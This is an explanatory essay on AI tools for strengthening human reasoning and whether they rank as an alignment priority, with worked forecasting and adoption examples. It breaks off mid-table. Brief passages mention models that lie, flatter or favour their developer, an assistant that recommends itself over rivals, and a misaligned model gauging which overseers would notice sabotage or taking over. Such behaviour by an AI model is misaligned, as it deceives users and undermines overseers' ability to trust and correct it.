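# AI tools for strengthening human reasoning as an alignment research priority

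## Epistemic dependence and the tools proposed against it

AI tools for human reasoning help people find out what is true, predict events or judge disputed questions, for example by checking facts in news stories, forecasting elections or charting the arguments on each side of a dispute. People who work on them call the field "AI for human reasoning" or "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means the practice of forming accurate beliefs. Some funders and researchers concerned with AI safety want far more of this work because they expect people to hand more and more of their thinking to AI, and want them to stay able to judge for themselves. Critics reply that the work belongs to general AI development or to software for citizens, and that researchers who study how to keep AI under control should work on other things.

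Suppose an official must decide whether to believe an AI company's claim that its models are safe. She is reading the *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its case about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) depends on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment of a kind nobody has yet found is very unlikely. The official has a week and no technical staff, so she asks an AI assistant for the report's weakest point. A minute later she has a clear, well-written answer, but she cannot tell whether it identifies the weakest point. If the assistant is Claude, she is also asking a company's product to assess the company. Anthropic did the same in a section of the report headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

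The official could turn to people instead, but she would still have to take somebody's word. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR's evaluators saw far more for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted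 it.

### Relying on experts and relying on AI

Philosophers were discussing this kind of dependence long before chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described a layman who has not done the inquiry behind a belief, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. His own example was relativity, whose mathematics he could not read. Hardwig thought the layman's belief was still rational, because he has good reasons to think that the physicist has good reasons. He argued that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder beliefs. Asking other experts about the first expert doesn't restore independence, because it only lengthens the chain of reliance, and a sound chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

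Applied to AI, epistemic dependence has the narrower meaning of relying on AI for beliefs or judgments that one can no longer check or form without it. A ministry becomes dependent in this sense if it once employed people who could read a technical safety case but let them go because an AI assistant was cheaper. An official who could never read one does not become dependent by asking AI for help, because no ability is lost. If the company's staff and the outside reviewers also rely on AI for their analysis, everyone may be relying on a system whose work nobody has checked.

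Hardwig's critics thought he portrayed the layman's trust in experts as too blind. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts: the arguments they exchange, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. How well the official can judge an AI adviser depends largely on being able to question it, look up its record and compare it with rivals.

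The official can ask a chatbot as many follow-up questions as she likes, but it is hard for her to know what the answers are worth. Goldman observed that a novice who can't follow a technical debate can still notice when one side meets every objection and the other doesn't. He also warned that quickness and polish mislead, because a well-coached witness has both. A language model is fluent whether it is right or wrong, so she can't judge its answers by their fluency. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that give away a struggling human expert. That description fits a medical image classifier better than a current chatbot, which can express doubt and lay out its reasoning. But that reasoning is also output, and she would need some way to know whether it reflects how the system got its answer.

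Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that the gap is deeper. Trust, unlike mere reliance, requires an agent who can be held to account, and nobody can answer for a system's results when nobody can fully grasp how it reaches them. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can do without this kind of trust, as they do with AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts protein shapes. Beisbart (2026) reports in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that the model has predicted more than 200 million structures, and that comparisons with data show a high fraction are highly accurate. Given this record, it seems fair to believe its next prediction.

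The reply works for proteins, which laboratories can measure, but not for the claim that undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, because no comparable set of checked answers exists for that claim. Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing an AI adviser is. Duede argues that the grounds for believing it reliable can't be reduced to those for instruments or to those for experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think it may be both an instrument and an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that no AI system has genuine expertise, however accurate it is. The official doesn't have to settle this question, because she needs evidence of reliability whichever view is right.

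### Scoring a track record

Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert's record in a field she doesn't understand by waiting until the expert's predictions can be checked. Only an astronomer can say today whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it does. Forecasts in general can be checked this way, which explains much of the interest in AI forecasters.

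Comparing forecasters takes a scoring rule. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose an AI adviser gives the official three forecasts about the coming year.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
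| A safety bill passes committee | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A company publishes its next risk report on time | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A regulator opens an inquiry | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The gaps sum to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses as its naive baseline. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

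Most of the adviser's loss comes from the late risk report, but 60% may still have been a good forecast, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. To check the adviser's calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, the official would need far more than three forecasts. Spiro sorted each model's answers to 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus into ten bands by stated probability, then checked how often the events in each band happened. When the models (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long superseded) put events at about 50%, those events typically happened less than half the time.

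Good calibration isn't enough by itself. If 30% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 30% chance has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but doesn't help anyone tell which ones will happen.

A good score also reflects skill only on the kind of question that was scored. An adviser who has predicted committee votes well may know nothing useful about hidden misalignment. A forecast that catastrophe is unlikely may never get a useful test, because a year without catastrophe would be expected if the risk had been 1% and not very surprising if it had been 20%.

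### Whether AI advisers have rivals

A patient who doubts a diagnosis gets a second opinion. The official can do the same by putting her question to models from three companies. Goldman worked out when such agreement counts for anything. Let X and Y be two advisers and H the claim. Given that X already accepts H, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when H is true than when H is false:

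P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H true) > P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H false)

A guru's followers fail the condition. They agree with him either way, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru.

AI models tend to make mistakes on the same questions, even when different companies built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges, so an official who gets the same verdict from all three has statistically not much more evidence than one verdict would provide. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlation,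 since adjusting for it left the correlation among the frontier models almost unchanged on this test.

Forecasts seem to show the same thing. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three older models' errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that correlation comes from defining error as the forecast minus the outcome. Every forecaster faces the same outcomes, so two people who answered 50% to everything would show a correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief. Questions with fixed answers give clearer evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote had no way to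 identify it.

Better models may not help, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more similar as they became more capable, which is also when people are most inclined to defer. It is also unclear whether switching companies helps much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike within one developer's models, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding weaker models to the panel brought in more independent evidence, but the effect on accuracy was mixed: the vote of a panel of eleven strong and weak models was less accurate than that of the three frontier models on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%). For the official, METR's dissent over the warning threshold is probably worth more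 than a third chatbot's agreement, provided METR's reviewers reached it independently.

One school holds that when an AI adviser is usually better than its user, its verdict should replace the user's own reasons altogether, because mixing in a worse judge's opinion lowers accuracy. Lange prefers that the user defer by default, except when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly missed. This advice is sensible but takes skill to follow, because the user has to know where the tested domain ends and have reasons of their own. Lange hopes that the rule will keep experts in practice, which seems optimistic when the default is to defer. Experimenters have begun to measure how AI help affects people's judgment.

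### The tools

Reasoning tools are meant to give people more to go on than a fluent answer. *Project ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes tools that fact-check what people are reading, search their stated views for contradictions, turn vague claims into measurable ones, and show how people of other ideologies would respond to an argument. The Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)*, a conversation with a researcher in the field, also covers scenario planning, standards for honest AI, and the atrophy of reasoning skills. Most of the debate concerns five kinds of tool.

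| Tool | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | A question with a deadline, plus news and data | A probability, often with reasons |
| Fact-checker | A claim, article or post | A verdict or correction, with sources |
| Argument map | Texts from a dispute | A diagram of which claims support or attack which others |
| Deliberation aid | Statements from many participants | A summary of where they agree and divide, or a draft that most could accept |
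| Oversight aid | AI work too hard or too plentiful for a person to check unaided | Critiques, smaller steps or opposing arguments that help the person judge it |

Researchers call the methods behind oversight aids scalable oversight. The tools that are easiest to score generally leave their users the least thinking to do. An AI forecaster builds a public track record, but an official can accept its number without thinking further. An argument map gives her material to think with, but it is much less clear how to show that the map is right.

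People arguing about who should build these tools often use three labels. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, though some use the term for all work that lowers the risk of AI catastrophe. Capabilities research improves the general abilities of AI systems. Civic technology is software that helps citizens and institutions share information, deliberate and decide. A single project can fit all three labels. For example, training a model to find flaws in a safety report helps people oversee AI, probably makes the model a better reasoner, and might be useful to a parliament.

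### Why threat models change the ranking

How researchers rank problems depends on their threat model, which is their account of how AI would lead to catastrophe. Some fear a deceptive superintelligence, a system far more capable than people that hides its aims until it can take control. Others fear a slow loss of human judgment. Forethought describes one way this could happen. Until now, a group's ability to gain influence has depended partly on having accurate beliefs. If people can hand every decision to capable AI, their own beliefs can become less accurate without them losing any influence, which removes one of the pressures to think clearly.

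A researcher who fears deceptive models would rank a public website that maps the arguments over AI regulation well below oversight aids, because it wouldn't help anyone catch one. A researcher who fears the loss of human judgment may rank it near the top, because it gives people practice in weighing arguments. The order can flip for a highly accurate AI forecaster that returns only a number. It could deepen the dependence that worries the second researcher, but the first might welcome it as a warning system, particularly if he shares the view in Forethought's list that most of the risk from misaligned AI comes from people underestimating a danger that turns out to be real.

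He might also object that training better forecasters produces more capable AI. Forethought distinguishes giving a model new abilities from learning to draw out and use the ones it already has. A misaligned model could probably use its latent abilities in a takeover whether or not people had learned to use them. On that view, a project that draws out existing forecasting skill can reduce the danger, while one that trains new skill into the model may add to it, even if the two products look identical to the official using them.

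## The proposal to rank collective reasoning alongside or above technical alignment

Many supporters of reasoning tools see them as a complement to technical alignment, which is alignment research in the narrow sense. Raymond Douglas suggested that they might matter more. Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, proposed that instead of aiming for an aligned superintelligence, people could aim for a civilisation coherent enough not to destroy itself. His post, on the forum LessWrong, is about a page long and heavily hedged. With the assumptions he left implicit filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

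1. Almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it, they will do so through failures of reasoning, of coordination or of control over their institutions.
2. A society that was good enough at those three things could remove nearly all of the existential risk that people create, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.
3. As AI becomes more capable, and so more dangerous, it will also make radical improvements in all three possible.
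4. Those improvements can spread before the most dangerous systems arrive.
5. People who work on them now can make them arrive sooner, or turn out better, than they otherwise would.
6. Therefore a large gain in collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy against existential risk, and perhaps a higher priority than technical alignment.

The first three premises are Douglas's core ideas. The fourth came up in his exchange with commenters, and without the fifth, the argument would give no reason to act.

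Even if all five are true, the ranking doesn't follow. A researcher choosing between the fields also needs a reason to think another year of work would do more good in one than the other, and Douglas doesn't estimate this. He does explain how progress in collective reasoning could make up for slow progress in alignment. If companies and governments saw the danger clearly and could trust each other to hold back, they could delay building superintelligence until someone had solved alignment, however long that took. In his replies he was more modest, calling the approach very hard but "not obviously harder than aligning powerful AIs" and probably complementary to alignment work.

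### Whether better reasoning would be enough

Lukas Finnveden gives a rough estimate for the first premise in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from unforced errors. His probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

This is one person's judgment about good calibration everywhere, an ideal that no tool will deliver. Suppose the risk is 10% and achieving that ideal would cut it to 4%. A tool that closed a fifth of the gap between people's current beliefs and well-calibrated ones would cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points if the benefit grows in proportion. But it might cut the risk by almost nothing if one overconfident company can still cause the catastrophe.

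Some disasters wouldn't result from errors. Douglas himself noted that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI for the chance that automated research cures them or their families in time. Better forecasts wouldn't necessarily change their minds. A commenter added other routes to disaster, such as a scientific fact that nobody discovers soon enough, or a danger that a few people understand but can't get others to listen to. Douglas agreed that he had skipped over a lot, and that "epistemics" was a stretch as a name for all of it. If the first premise covers every failure to understand something, it is nearly true by definition but gives little guidance about what to build.

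Commenters also doubted the second premise. One thought no level of competence would make a society safe for good, because new problems would keep coming. Douglas accepted this and said the realistic goal was a tipping point beyond which people can keep solving problems as they arise. Another feared that the necessary coordination would reduce individuals to drones. Douglas thought that unlikely, since people probably need to rule out only a small number of things, though he expected some concentration of power. He acknowledged that the easy way to make a civilisation coherent is to put a dictator in charge, so he wants governments to become better at preventing catastrophic misuse and democratic oversight of them to become stronger.

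Douglas called this a possible "civilizational alignment problem". A commenter argued that existing institutions look well aligned by the standards people apply to AI. Congress can tell the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed will broadly do so within legal and ethical limits. Anyone who built an AI with the same powers and restraint, the commenter said, would get credit for solving alignment. Douglas replied that he hadn't meant to say which problem was harder, but that aligning an AI to run the central bank would leave open whether it should answer to another institution or to some combination of people's preferences. Solving either the technical or the civilizational problem would therefore seem to leave a good part of the other unsolved.

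### Reasons to start early

The fifth premise requires early work to have lasting effects. Finnveden gives several reasons to expect this, though he considers them less solid than the case that the subject is important. People who reason badly also struggle to recognise better methods, so bad reasoning can sustain itself. Agreement is also easier to reach early, while people still expect a new method of inquiry to confirm what they believe. A party that has already seen an AI adviser contradict its platform has a motive to oppose it. Finally, AI companies might invest steadily in forecasting and strategic analysis, or they might put nearly all their systems to work on technical research. Finnveden finds both futures plausible, but admits this might only reflect his own ignorance.

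Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the point about self-reinforcement in Forethought's *AI impacts on epistemics* (2026). In their good trajectory, tools that trace a claim to its origin and flag manipulative language make deception harder, which gives people more reason to be honest, and people with better information choose better tools. In the bad trajectory, persuasive but unreliable material spreads, and people retreat into bubbles where AI systems filter nearly everything they read and they meet fewer outsiders who might correct them. The unreliable material also becomes training data for the next generation of models, which damages the judgment even of the people who spread it.

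Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt cite the Scientific Revolution as a case of good reasoning reinforcing itself, and cults that cut members off from doubting relatives as a case of bad reasoning doing the same. These examples show that such loops exist, but not how strong they are. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge two forces that limit the loops. It takes effort to keep improving or degrading a society's reasoning, and people adapt, for example by distrusting sources that have misled them. They expect AI to weaken both forces, because automated labour makes the effort easier to supply and people adapt at human speed. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly people would have to adapt to keep up. If they do adapt in time, the effects of an early push in either direction will fade.

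Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, gives the clearest account of what an early push would involve. Developers can collect specialised training data and write performance tests, which give other developers something to aim at if they are good. They can also build scaffolding, the software around a model that divides a task into steps and supplies the right information at each step. They can persuade companies and governments to spend computing power on the chosen tools, and remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface or users' worries about privacy. A small team can do much of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires rivals to agree.

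The proposal is a form of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect speedups of a few weeks or months for tools that are already fashionable or profitable, and many months or even years for neglected ones. They don't claim that anyone can bring an important tool forward by decades. Even a short speedup could matter if it changes which technology arrives first, for example if reliable treaty verification becomes available before the weapons that a treaty would have to cover.

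### How many people should do this work

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on AI applications of this kind now, and that the right share could later exceed half. But their figure also covers work other than reasoning tools, such as automating alignment research, securing AI models against theft and detecting new pathogens. Someone could therefore accept the 30% and still want most of those people to work on technical alignment.

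80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, is more cautious. In its profile of the field, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi rates the work "Sometimes recommended" and tells readers they might do even more good on one of the organization's top-priority problems. She would like roughly a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people to take it up, who could make it easier for others to join if the field proves promising. She is cautious because few jobs exist, nobody is sure which projects help, and some could do harm. She recommends projects that the market neglects, that do little to advance dangerous capabilities and that are hard to misuse, but admits that these are hard to pick out in practice.

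Qureshi drew extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's article, and Vaintrob and Hadshar both gave input on the profile, so her broad agreement with Forethought adds little independent evidence for its view. Her reservations are more informative because she reached them from largely the same material. She notes that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic than 80,000 Hours, and that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the field.

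### Time, and the example of the internet

A commenter on Douglas's post said the strategy assumes that AI progress is slow enough for good tools to become cheap and widespread before it is too late. Douglas agreed that a very fast takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would make the plan fail. But he thought people could get much more out of existing models, and that the tools everyone needs might require nothing better than Claude 4, the current Claude generation when he wrote in July 2025. He said tools that need stronger models, such as aids for international negotiation or for overseeing AI companies, have to reach only a few people.

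Models have advanced a long way since then, so if he was right about Claude 4, they have been capable enough for the widely used tools for more than a year. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden wrote that they were fairly confident developers could already build several highly useful applications but hadn't. A commenter on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* asked why anyone should wait for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) when many of the building blocks exist. This answers the worry about whether the models are good enough, but if useful tools stay unbuilt or unused for a year, it is harder to believe that society will adopt them within a few years.

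Finnveden's *Project ideas* says that one of the best arguments against working on hard policy questions now is that AI might later solve them. But AI may develop the abilities that cause a problem before it can analyse that problem. For example, AI advice on how countries should manage an explosion in AI capabilities is of little use if it arrives when the explosion is already under way.

One commenter told Douglas that someone in 1980, given a description of both the internet and Claude 4, would have expected the internet to do far more for coordination and sensible decisions. In practice, the commenter said, the internet "was not great at this". The commenter expected people who try to steer AI towards better reasoning to have about as much effect as internet activists had. A second commenter, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative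 and said it declined later, when companies such as Facebook found that rage increased engagement and tuned their products accordingly. This commenter saw early signs of the same thing in AI models that lied, cheated or flattered their users, and expected commercial and military pressure to make it worse.

Douglas said he too expected current models to make things both better and worse by default, but he gave three reasons why AI might go better than the internet. First, the heads of AI companies have a stronger motive to cooperate, because the average one is somewhat worried about causing extinction, while the average head of a social media company may be fine with a product that is bad for the world. Second, control over AI is concentrated, so AI may be easier to steer. Third, much of the benefit comes from making a limited number of powerful people better informed and better able to coordinate.

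The first two reasons seem weak. An executive who fears extinction may still race, because stopping alone would let a rival take the lead, and a small group that controls AI can use it for their own benefit. The third is stronger, but it changes the proposal from improving the reasoning of a whole society to giving good advice to a few thousand officials and executives. That is much more manageable, but it does much less for everyone else's ability to judge them.

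The first commenter was more hopeful about AI systems that negotiate better than the best humans, provided people can tell that such a system isn't subtly helping its developer. Another thought the strategy should lead technical researchers to prioritise reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Both points make the proposal depend partly on technical alignment, the work it might outrank. Favouring the developer and flattering the user are both alignment failures, and better software around the model may not fix them.

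### Fields where feedback is slow

The way developers train models gives reason to doubt Premise 3, which assumes that AI will improve people's judgment about as fast as it creates new dangers. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check, such as a proof checker or software tests. No such check exists for whether a foreign policy is sound or a philosophical distinction is useful. AI could therefore keep accelerating science and engineering, which produce new technologies to manage, while helping much less with the strategy and philosophy that people need to manage them.

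Finnveden made a similar distinction in 2024 between "understanding", such as forecasting, policy and philosophy, and "building", such as programming and biological research. Building usually has quicker feedback, suits precise mathematical models and divides more easily into specialised parts. Understanding requires people to combine messy evidence from many fields, often on questions where politics distorts their judgment. Finnveden allows for exceptions, but he suspects it would be safer for AI to be relatively better at understanding. It is also easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, so training that relies on easy measurements could favour persuasion.

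He sees the imbalance as a reason to do this work, since the market won't correct it on its own. One of his remedies is to have AI write and resolve many forecasting questions, which would supply training signal where little exists. Another is to train capable models only on old data. A model trained on nothing written after 2015 could forecast events up to the present, and researchers could score its ten-year predictions immediately. He also recommends research on scalable oversight and experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth about questions that are hard to verify.

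These remedies look promising for forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. They are much less developed for philosophy and long-range strategy. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry most about conceptual research, because people are poor at telling in the moment whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them. A model trained on people's approval could become very good at producing satisfying explanations. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest looking for self-play methods that there is some reason to trust, in which a model improves by competing or working with copies of itself, but they don't have one for conceptual research. Scalable oversight, the most general of the remedies, is already a branch of alignment research, so the two priorities involve some of the same work.

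### Better tools in the hands of hostile groups

A commenter asked Douglas why the tools, if they work, wouldn't produce a few factions, each peaceful within itself and mostly careful about evidence, but wrong about something crucial and hostile to the others. Each would be better at pursuing its mistake than it is today. The bubbles that Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt describe would make this outcome more likely, since members of one faction would rarely encounter another's evidence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help small cliques take and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

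Qureshi responds to the related objection that people will misuse the tools. She guesses that truly malicious actors are not that common, that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed coordination, and that wide access would stop any one group from gaining a dangerous advantage. But factions can fight in good faith, and giving all of them better tools may only make them more evenly matched.

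Finnveden's answer is more relevant. He wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same time, and he wants institutions with different political loyalties to check the methods behind them. Groups could even train their own truth-seeking AIs and compare their conclusions. If a conservative and a progressive institute each built a forecaster, and both forecasters predicted that a bill would raise unemployment, the bill's supporters would find it harder to dismiss the forecast as partisan.

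This could narrow disputes over facts, though less than it seems. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so two institutes could agree because their models share an error. It would also do little to resolve disputes over values. Two countries could agree on the probability that an AI project will fail disastrously and still disagree about whether the potential benefits justify the risk.

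### Whether companies would build the tools anyway

The fifth premise fails if businesses would produce the same tools at about the same time. Qureshi concedes that this is partly true, since AI companies are racing to improve general reasoning and customers will pay for some applications. She answers that a project can still make a tool available sooner, or attract money and knowledge that speed up later tools, and that it can choose tools with little commercial appeal. Traders will pay for forecasts of share prices, but there is less money in predicting many other things, or in software for reasoning about ethics.

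Qureshi cites mRNA vaccines as an example of the lag between a technology and its use. Scientists had proved the underlying method by the mid-2000s, but COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody could make a vaccine against a virus that had not yet appeared, and less than a year was very fast for vaccine development. Finnveden's advice is more useful for choosing a project. He would avoid problems that more computing power will solve by default, or that industry already has strong reasons to work on, such as making AI better at carrying out tasks by itself.

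How much a speed-up is worth depends on when the tool would otherwise have arrived and how quickly people adopt it. Suppose a nonprofit is building a tool that checks the safety claims in AI companies' risk reports. The decisions that the tool could improve are spread evenly over two years, from month 12 to month 36. After release, its use grows steadily from none of the decision-makers to all of them. If T is the month of release and R is the number of months that use takes to spread, the share of decision-makers using the tool in month t is

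use(t) = (t − T) / R, held between 0 and 1

The tool's coverage, the share of decisions that people make with its help, is the average of use(t) over the two years. If the tool is released in month 18 and R = 6, use averages one half for the first six months after release, equivalent to three months of full use, and is complete for the remaining twelve. Coverage is therefore 15 months out of 24, or 62.5%. Release in month 12 gives 21 out of 24, or 87.5%. The table shows coverage for the default release date and for release six months earlier, under these invented assumptions.

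| Release without the project | Use spreads in 6 months | Use spreads in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 100% → 100% (no gain) | 71.9% → 87.5% (15.6 points) |
| Month 18 | 62.5% → 87.5% (25 points) | 28.1% → 50% (21.9 points) |
| Month 30 | 12.5% → 37.5% (25 points) | 3.1% → 12.5% (9.4 points) |
| Month 42 | 0% → 0% (no gain) | 0% → 0% (no gain) |

Releasing a tool six months earlier can affect a quarter of all the decisions or none of them. It gains nothing if a popular tool would have arrived early enough anyway, or if the tool would still arrive too late. If a company was going to release an equally good tool in month 18 and the nonprofit releases its own only one month before that, the gain falls from 25 percentage points to about 4, assuming fast adoption.

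The tool's value also depends on how often it prevents serious errors. If there are 40 important decisions and the tool prevents a serious error in one of every 20 that it informs, raising coverage by 25 percentage points means it informs ten more decisions and prevents half an error on average. That could easily be worthwhile if the errors are catastrophic, but nobody knows the actual success rate.

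Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's point about reversing the order of events applies when a single decision matters most. If that decision falls in month 17, a tool released in month 18 comes too late to help. A tool released in month 12 would have reached 83% of decision-makers by then if it takes six months to spread to all of them, but only 21% if it takes 24 months.

### Adoption and trust once AI does the building

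The speed of adoption can matter more than the release date. If use of the tool due in month 18 took 6 months to spread instead of 24, coverage would rise from 28.1% to 62.5%, a bigger gain than releasing the tool six months earlier would bring at either speed. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect adoption to become more important as AI takes over software development and research.

In their account, the main obstacle in 2024 was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, the obstacle was increasingly that too few people had made a serious effort to turn good models into good tools. Once AI can do the design, engineering and experiments, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. The remaining difficulties will be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate on questions where nobody can easily check the answers.

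The difficulty varies with the tool. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry less about forecasting tools, which can earn trust through a public record of predictions. A tool for identifying misinformation is riskier, because whoever runs a widely trusted one has enormous influence. Building a good one now takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible developers tend to have more of. Once computing power is the main requirement, well-funded propagandists can compete on more equal terms.

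Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call one of the dangers trust lock-in. Suppose a ministry adopts a mediocre assistant in 2027 because it is the first to read safety reports tolerably well. Staff get used to it, other departments adopt it too, and when an official asks whether to switch, the assistant recommends itself and criticises its rivals. Even a better, cheaper product might then struggle to replace it. To guard against this, they want tools that outsiders can inspect, with records that could settle disputes over which tool to trust. They also suggest that, because the organisations with the most computing power may not have the best incentives, smaller groups with better incentives publish evaluations of everyone's tools, which could be cheaper than building their own.

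Following their advice would also change which skills the field needs. If AI can soon write the software cheaply, someone who understands how a ministry chooses its advisers, or who can design a fair test of an AI's judgment, may contribute more than another programmer. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also favour getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they aren't very good yet. They recognise that this could entrench a poor tool, but reply that some tool will benefit from being first anyway, and that people who worry about lock-in shouldn't leave that position to others. This makes sense only if the early tool is better than the one that would otherwise be adopted, or if its makers can improve it before users stop checking its output. If the tool misleads the officials who rely on it, each extra point of coverage in the table adds to the harm.

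## The objection that the work is capabilities research or civic technology

Critics give two reasons why reasoning tools could be the wrong project for alignment researchers, even if the tools work well and arrive in time. Some say that training models to forecast and reason makes them more capable, and therefore more dangerous. Others say that reasoning tools are civic technology, because they change institutions but leave AI systems as they are. Critics are likely to raise the first objection against a company that trains a new forecasting model, and the second against a charity that runs public deliberations on an existing model.

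### Whether better reasoning makes AI more dangerous

A model trained only to predict people can learn much of what it would need to manipulate them. Suppose a company trains a model to predict how a parliamentary committee will vote. To do this well, the model has to learn what each member wants, whom they listen to and what might change their minds. A lobbyist could use the same knowledge to decide which members to approach and which arguments to use. A misaligned model could use similar skills to work out which of its overseers would notice sabotage.

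In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden replies by comparing abilities with each other instead of asking whether AI has become more able overall. For persuasion, he would compare how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything at all. He cites a test in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods.

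That is encouraging, but the ratio can improve even as the model gets better at deceiving people. If a model that used to convince 40% of listeners of a truth and 20% of a falsehood now convinces 90% and 40%, the ratio has risen from 2 to 2.25, but the model can deceive twice as many people. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm the extra deception does, which the ratio doesn't measure.

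Drawing out skill that a model already has would also be safer than training new skill into it, but Finnveden expects real projects to do some of both. Nobody can therefore settle the objection for all reasoning tools at once.

### Measuring the overlap with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to replace this kind of argument with measurement. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They listed arguments for and against research on truthful AI and called both sets dubious. Supporters say that truthful AI would counter propaganda, and that making AI truthful requires making it honest. Opponents say that truthfulness is another word for accuracy, which AI research as a whole already pursues.

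Their method has three steps. They collected many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and put each benchmark on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, and used it to give each model a single capability score:

capability score of a model = Σ (weight of benchmark × model's standardised result on it)

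Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. This figure, the Spearman correlation, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

An invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks shows how this works.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Admits ignorance |
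|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | −1.5 | 45 | 40% |
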